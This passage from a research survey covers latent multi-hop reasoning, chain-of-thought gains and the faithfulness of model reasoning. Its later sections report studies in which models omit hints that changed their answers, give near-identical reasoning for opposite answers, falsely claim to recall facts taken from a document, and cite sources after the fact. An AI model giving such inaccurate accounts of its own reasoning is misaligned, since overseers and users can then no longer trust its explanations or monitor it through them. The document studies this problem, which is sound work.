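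These failures don't occur with all knowledge. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two new facts without writing out intermediate steps if both had appeared in the same training document, or if one was new and the other came from the original training. Tests may therefore underestimate models' abilities when they use invented facts and overestimate them when they use familiar ones.

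Newer models also depend less on written steps. Greenblatt designed the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%, and chose facts that rarely occur together. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% with filler after the question, but every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

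An informal test of a later OpenAI model has gone further. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a blog post, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with no reasoning tokens in any response. One question starts from a city and the inventor who gave the city's airport its name. The model must count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions describe the city indirectly, which adds more steps:

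| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The post's tentative explanation is that Astra runs some of its layers more than once, which would give it several chances to retrieve a fact. The questions are few and handpicked, but a two-hop question that once required written steps may no longer need them, so researchers need to measure the direct baseline again for each new model.

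Smaller models are still far from this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and tested them on simple two-hop questions about birth years. Only the 8-billion-parameter models made real progress, reaching about 50% after training on a trillion tokens. They lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

### Where step-by-step prompts helped

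Before reasoning models became common, chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly with maths and logic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

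Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models themselves and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Writing out steps helped mainly with carrying out calculations and less with planning them. This fits the idea that written steps store intermediate results, although a program built to solve the equations did even better.

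They found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts. The two-hop studies had different results, possibly because they kept only questions whose separate facts the model knew. Without that filter, many wrong answers could come from missing facts or other problems that reasoning in steps doesn't fix.

The finding that reasoning steps barely help with knowledge questions has not held for models trained to reason. On SimpleQA, for example, thinking roughly doubled GPT-5's accuracy. Sprague and colleagues tested a prompt on models that mostly lacked this training, and they called for methods that make better use of intermediate computation.

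### Examples with invalid reasoning

Several early experiments put faulty reasoning into the worked examples of a few-shot prompt. If models learn how to reason from the examples, this should remove most of the benefit. It did not. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) gives these scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a second set of questions:

| Worked examples | GSM8K | Second question set |
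|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 | 45.2 |

The invalid examples kept 73% of the gain on GSM8K and 76% on the second set. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of hard tasks. Invalid examples worked nearly as well as valid ones there, and better than examples without reasoning. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), invalid examples barely changed the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the researchers concluded that their examples mainly fixed the output format.

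The reasoning in a model's own answer may still matter. In the 2022 experiment, the models usually wrote sensible steps even after faulty examples, and their reasoning looked much like what they wrote after valid ones. The examples seem to have prompted the models to use a skill they already had. This resembles the results with random labels in classification, where examples mostly helped models recognise the task.

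Most current models need no such prompting. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought little or no gain in accuracy and made them slower. Many other recent models also wrote out steps without being asked. Ma and Hewitt's step-by-step cue likewise made little difference to reasoning models. Such a small gain is weak evidence about the value of reasoning itself, because the model reasons under both prompts.

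### The same questions with invented names

A model may do well on a familiar document because it remembers the subject. To measure this, Tighidet and colleagues built *MemoReason* from the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, with 12 questions about each. They wrote ten invented versions of each document, changing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers but keeping the rest of each sentence and the steps needed to answer the questions. For example, if the original gave a total and its parts, the new numbers still had to add up.

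One invented document says that Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and that the Sovereign Pact Stability Council formed in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. A model can't have memorised the answer, but the subtraction is no harder than with a real country.

The researchers tested nine models, all of which had the document in the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the real documents to the invented ones:

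| Type of question | Range across models | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with a different answer in the invented version | −8.1 to −6.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Finding a stated answer that differs in the invented version | −9.3 to −1.9 | 6 of 9 |
| Reasoning, with the same answer in both versions | −6.0 to +1.5 | 3 of 9 |

(The paper's abstract gives drops of "up to 15.7%", which is the largest result for one model on one type of reasoning question.)

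Familiarity clearly helps models reason, but it also helps them find answers in a text. In the figures behind the table, accuracy fell by about 7 points on average when models had to reason to a changed answer and by about 5.5 points when they only had to find one in the text. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from reading about unfamiliar things.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models skip the reasoning and recall the answer. If they do, many of their mistakes on the invented documents should match the answers for the real documents. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the mistakes on reasoning questions did. Because an invented name might give the model nothing to recall, the researchers also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share was still 2.0% to 3.2%.

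Direct recall is therefore not the main cause of the errors on invented documents. The test is less informative about success on real documents, where a remembered answer is also correct. A model could give that answer from memory, or use it to check its reasoning, without anyone noticing.

Familiarity can also help without supplying the answer. A model trained on text about the Apollo missions already has some information about their order and about NASA, so it can more easily work out what "the agency" or "the previous mission" refers to. With an invented space programme, it has to get this information from the text before it can do any arithmetic. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism. For one OLMo model, documents whose names were more common in the training text did not show a clearly larger drop.

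The smaller effect on questions with unchanged answers is also hard to explain by easier reading alone, because those documents were just as unfamiliar. A familiar answer may be easier to recognise as correct. But the groups contain different questions, so they may also differ in difficulty.

For judging the value of reasoning, the most useful results are the gains on both versions of the documents:

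| Comparison | Change on real documents | Change on invented documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think instead of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +15.0 | +12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort instead of low | +3.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort instead of medium | −1.6 | −1.6 |

Most of the OLMo gain remained after names were changed so that memorised answers could no longer help, so memorised test items can't explain that part. The two OLMo models were trained differently, which could account for some of the difference between them. GPT-OSS used the same weights at every effort level. Its gain from medium effort was smaller, but most of it also remained after the names were changed. The OLMo comparison covers only reasoning questions, while the GPT-OSS rows cover all questions.

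### Do models stop reasoning when told to?

On/off comparisons assume that the "off" answers contain no reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei and colleagues checked this with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and three Qwen3 models. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained a real inference step, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. A restatement of the question or a relevant fact didn't count. Five human annotators agreed with these judgements 98.8% of the time on average.

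The percentages of responses with visible inference were:

| Type of question | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode off, with an instruction to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 | 62.0 |

The open-ended questions were all maths problems, which may require more reasoning than factual questions do. But with thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote out inferences on 82.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice humanities questions, while Qwen3-32B did so on only 4.1%. The problem can therefore be serious for one model and negligible for another on the same test.

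The form of the question also affects how often a model reasons visibly. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, on numerical multiple-choice questions and rewritten versions of them. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the original questions, compared with 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was right, and 90% when the model had to produce the number itself.

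If a model still reasons in some of its answers when thinking is off, the comparison can hide much of the gain from thinking. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right when it answers directly and 70% when it reasons, and it reasons in 60% of its answers with thinking off. Its measured accuracy with thinking off is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 58%, so the apparent gain is 12 points rather than the true 30.

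Forcing a direct answer can distort the comparison in the other direction. Instructing models to answer without reasoning lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box instead lowered accuracy for four models from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some of that loss probably occurred because the models needed to work through the problem. But the scoring counted only the contents of the first box, and some models put their working in it, left it empty or corrected the answer afterwards.

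### What a study needs before it can credit reasoning

A study can separate the six explanations with a few additional conditions, all using the same weights, questions and sampling settings:

- **Separate facts:** Ask about each fact on its own first, and analyse the questions whose facts the model knows. Otherwise, better recall may look like better inference.
- **Scoring:** Use the same answer format in every condition, have people grade a sample, and count abstentions separately.
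- **Computation:** Include filler text as long as the reasoning trace.
- **Attempts:** Include a vote over several direct answers. Sprague and colleagues recommended matching the total computation in this way.
- **Familiarity:** Repeat the test with invented names and numbers, supplying any facts the model needs.
- **Baseline:** Check the "off" answers for reasoning, and report results with and without the answers that contain it.
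- **Dependence on the steps:** Change one step and see whether the answer changes with it.

For the 80 films whose directors and birth years the model knew, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48 |
| Vote over several direct answers | 51 |
| Filler as long as the reasoning | 56 |
| Written steps | 72 |

Steps add 24 correct answers, but filler with no content adds 8, so the other 16 depend on what the model writes. To test whether those 16 depend on inference, researchers could change "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*" in the trace to "Ridley Scott directed *Jaws*" and let the model continue. If it answers 1937, the year of Scott's birth, it has used the written step. If it still answers 1946, it may have corrected the false step or reached the answer without using it.

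## Does the written reasoning show which source the model used?

Written reasoning doesn't reliably show which source a model used. It often omits hints that changed the answer, and it can be nearly the same whether the model goes on to accept or reject a document's claim. Phrases such as "according to the document" are worth checking, but they don't prove where the answer came from. Changing the document and asking again is a much better test.

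### Influence and truthful report

A reasoning trace can influence an answer and still be wrong about what produced it. Suppose the prompt contains the false document about the 2024 Olympics, and the model writes, "I remember that Cape Town hosted the Games." If changing "Cape Town" to "Madrid" in that sentence changes the answer, the sentence influences the answer. But the claim to remember is still false, because the model got the city from the document.

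Conversely, a model might settle on "Cape Town" while reading the document and then correctly write that the document names Cape Town. Deleting that sentence from the reasoning would not change the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: the steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. In one example, a model has to add the sides of a triangle measuring 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt includes a false hint that the total is 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. Editing a step, as in the test with the director of *Jaws*, can't detect this omission because it tests only whether the written step influences the answer.

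### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can test for omissions by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In an early demonstration, Turpin, Michael and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

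Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a statement that the answer is C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

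*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate of acknowledging them ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints about an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The rates also depend on the grading method, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

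Many reasoning models produce a thinking text and a separate visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

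The keywords included "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which also occur in ordinary reasoning, especially in long texts. The count may therefore overstate how many acknowledgements the thinking text contains. The omissions from visible answers are harder to dismiss, because GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint in 819 cases and none of its visible answers contained a keyword.

Planted hints are an artificial test, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that reasoning that left out a hint often still mattered to the answer when tested in other ways. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no hints. They asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that argued for "yes" both times or "no" both times. The rate was as high as 13% for some models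 in public use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. This method catches unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction, so the true rates could be higher.

Training can make models mention hints more often. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call a trace faithful if another model can use it to predict the answer to a changed question, such as the same question without the hint. Training gpt-oss-120b on this goal raised a monitor's detection score by 35 points. The score measures how well the monitor identifies both the answers that a hint had changed and those it had not. The improvement did not extend to hints against an answer. Before this training, larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

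### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

Hints test whether a model mentions an outside influence. In a knowledge conflict, an accurate report would also have to show how the model weighed the document against its memory. Jeripity Venkata studied this in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind*, published in May 2026, with 200 questions and eight models. (Two of the eight are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking switched on, and another two are the same models with it off.)

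Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. One prompt showed the model its earlier answer and then presented the document as a new source. Another told the model to use only the document, and a third told it to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

The main analysis compared the new-source prompt with the own-knowledge prompt on questions about obscure subjects. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Software removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, with 1 meaning the closest match:

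| Pairs of reasoning texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Pairs of reasoning texts for opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs for the same answer (0.784 / 0.817). Subtracting the similarity between reasoning texts for different questions from both scores gives 95%.

One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the document listed him as a politician. Under the new-source prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he was an astronomer, helped discover Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and also taught guitar. It then suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and accepted the document's answer. Under the own-knowledge prompt, it recalled the same three facts but rejected the document because it did not match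 them. The similarity score was 0.916, and Claude rated its confidence at 4 both times.

The three facts show that Claude had relevant knowledge in both cases, but not why that knowledge decided the answer in only one. The sentence about a second Tsutomu Seki reveals a difference, but it may be an excuse for following the document rather than the reason Claude followed it.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The similarity score mostly reflects subject and wording, so two texts about the same astronomer will score highly even if one adds a "not" that reverses a key claim. The software also removed the phrases in which a model would name its source. The result shows that the recalled facts stayed much the same, but it can't show whether statements about the source were accurate.

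The sample is also small, with between 3 and 13 reversed pairs per model. The analysis left out responses that gave neither answer, which made up 22% to 51% of each model's responses to obscure questions under the new-source prompt. The study has a single independent author, and no other group appears to have repeated it. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer. In the five GPT-4o pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, the reasoning cited specific facts under the new-source prompt and referred to a lack of specific knowledge under the other.

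On obscure questions, models were more likely to accept the false answer when their stated confidence was lower. They also gave higher confidence ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, so prior knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings. For Claude, the link between confidence and following the document reversed from one prompt to another, so the same rating can mean different things even within one model.

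The hidden thinking text may be more revealing than the visible reasoning. Across reversed pairs, similarity was 0.709 for thinking text and 0.787 for visible reasoning. Gemini accounted for most of this gap, and Claude showed none. However, thinking text might vary more than visible reasoning even when the answer stays the same. To rule this out, the study would need to report the similarity of thinking text in those cases.

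### Do models use the documents they find?

When a model searches for information, its transcript records what it retrieved and what it wrote next. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu et al., 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each piece of thinking was consistent with the documents just retrieved and used them properly. On HotpotQA, the search models Search-R1 and ReSearch passed 56.4% and 58.6% of the time. Another model, DeSA, passed only 8% to 16% of the time, depending on its size, though the larger version answered about as many questions correctly as Search-R1.

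This score measures agreement between two texts, so a model could pass by recalling a fact that the document also contains, or fail by starting another search without commenting on what it had read. One version of Search-R1 often failed this way and scored 23.6%. The judge is also imperfect. An earlier version of Claude matched 85% of the labels that one of the researchers gave to 100 examples by hand.

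Rewarding this kind of agreement during training raised Search-R1's average score on seven question sets from 0.608 to 0.697 and slightly improved its accuracy. But the same judge model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring.

Citations have a similar weakness. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. A model could answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that supports the answer. The citation would be correct, but it would look the same as one from a model that had relied on the document.

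Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested citations by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asking the question again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved like this in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and in 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search models trained from Qwen did no better.

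Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they used a different model and lacked some of the controls in the later experiment. Neither figure is the share of answers that came from memory. When a citation moves, it shows that matching words can change which document the model cites, but the answer may still have come from the original document.

### What can a reader infer from a stated source?

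If a model writes "according to the document", the reader can check whether the document contains the claim. If it does, the claim is grounded. But when the model's memory and the document agree, the written reasoning can't show which one the model used, as Yu, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026).

A model's claim to be using its own knowledge ("from what I know") is harder to check, and it is sometimes false. Jeripity Venkata used software to search for such claims in responses that followed a false document. It flagged 15.2% of these responses for Llama 4 Maverick and 3.6% to 6.2% for the other models, although about 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms. In one genuine case, the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, where none exists.

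Asking the model directly may help in simple cases. In *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), four open models answered a question and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. But copying in the model's stored activity for the question and answer from a run with a different kind of document changed the report every time, even though the words were identical. The report therefore depends on something left over from producing the answer and isn't just a fresh guess based on the text.

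That leftover information may show only that a relevant document was available. When given a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported using it, although they would have answered "Paris" without it. The experiment also kept only runs whose initial report matched the researchers' expectations, so it can't establish how accurate such reports usually are.

A model's hidden states can show more directly which source it used. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on these states that distinguished memory from context with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1. However, each training example made only one source available, and in ordinary use a model often has both.

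### Changing the document

A tester can determine whether an answer depends on a document by changing the document. Suppose an accurate article says that Paris hosted the 2024 Games and the model answers "Paris". The tester replaces "Paris" with "Lyon" throughout, updates any details that would reveal the change, and asks again in a new conversation. Asking the question without the document shows whether the model could have answered from memory.

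| Answer with the edited article | Answer with no article | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Something else, or none | The article supplies the answer |
| Lyon | Paris | The model can recall the answer, but the article decides it |
| Paris | Paris | The model answers from memory despite the article |
| Paris | Something else, or none | Another part of the article may help the model recall the answer |

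Each version needs several runs, because sampling alone can change an answer. A paraphrase that keeps "Paris" is a further check, because the answer should stay the same. If the model answers "Lyon" with the edited article and "Paris" with no article, the test shows that the model used the article over memory when the two disagreed. It can't show how much memory contributed to the original answer, because either source would have been enough.

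Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used this test on questions about scientific papers. They trained Qwen3-4B by having a larger model guide the answers it wrote, then compared it with the untrained version. For each paper, they changed one fact that determined the answer. Their main measure covers only questions that a model answered correctly from the original paper:

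bypass rate = old answer kept after the edit / correct answers on the original paper

Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%, but also raised the bypass rate from 20.1% to 35.8%. Accuracy on the edited papers fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Paraphrasing the papers left most of the gain intact, so the trained model wasn't just reacting badly to edited text. With the necessary evidence deleted, the model correctly declined to answer only 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%.

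The bypass rate rose by about 5 points on questions where the untrained model, when not shown the paper, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and by about 20 points where that preference was strongest. This suggests that training made the model rely more on answers it already favoured. If the model had been tested only on the original papers, the change would have looked like better reading.
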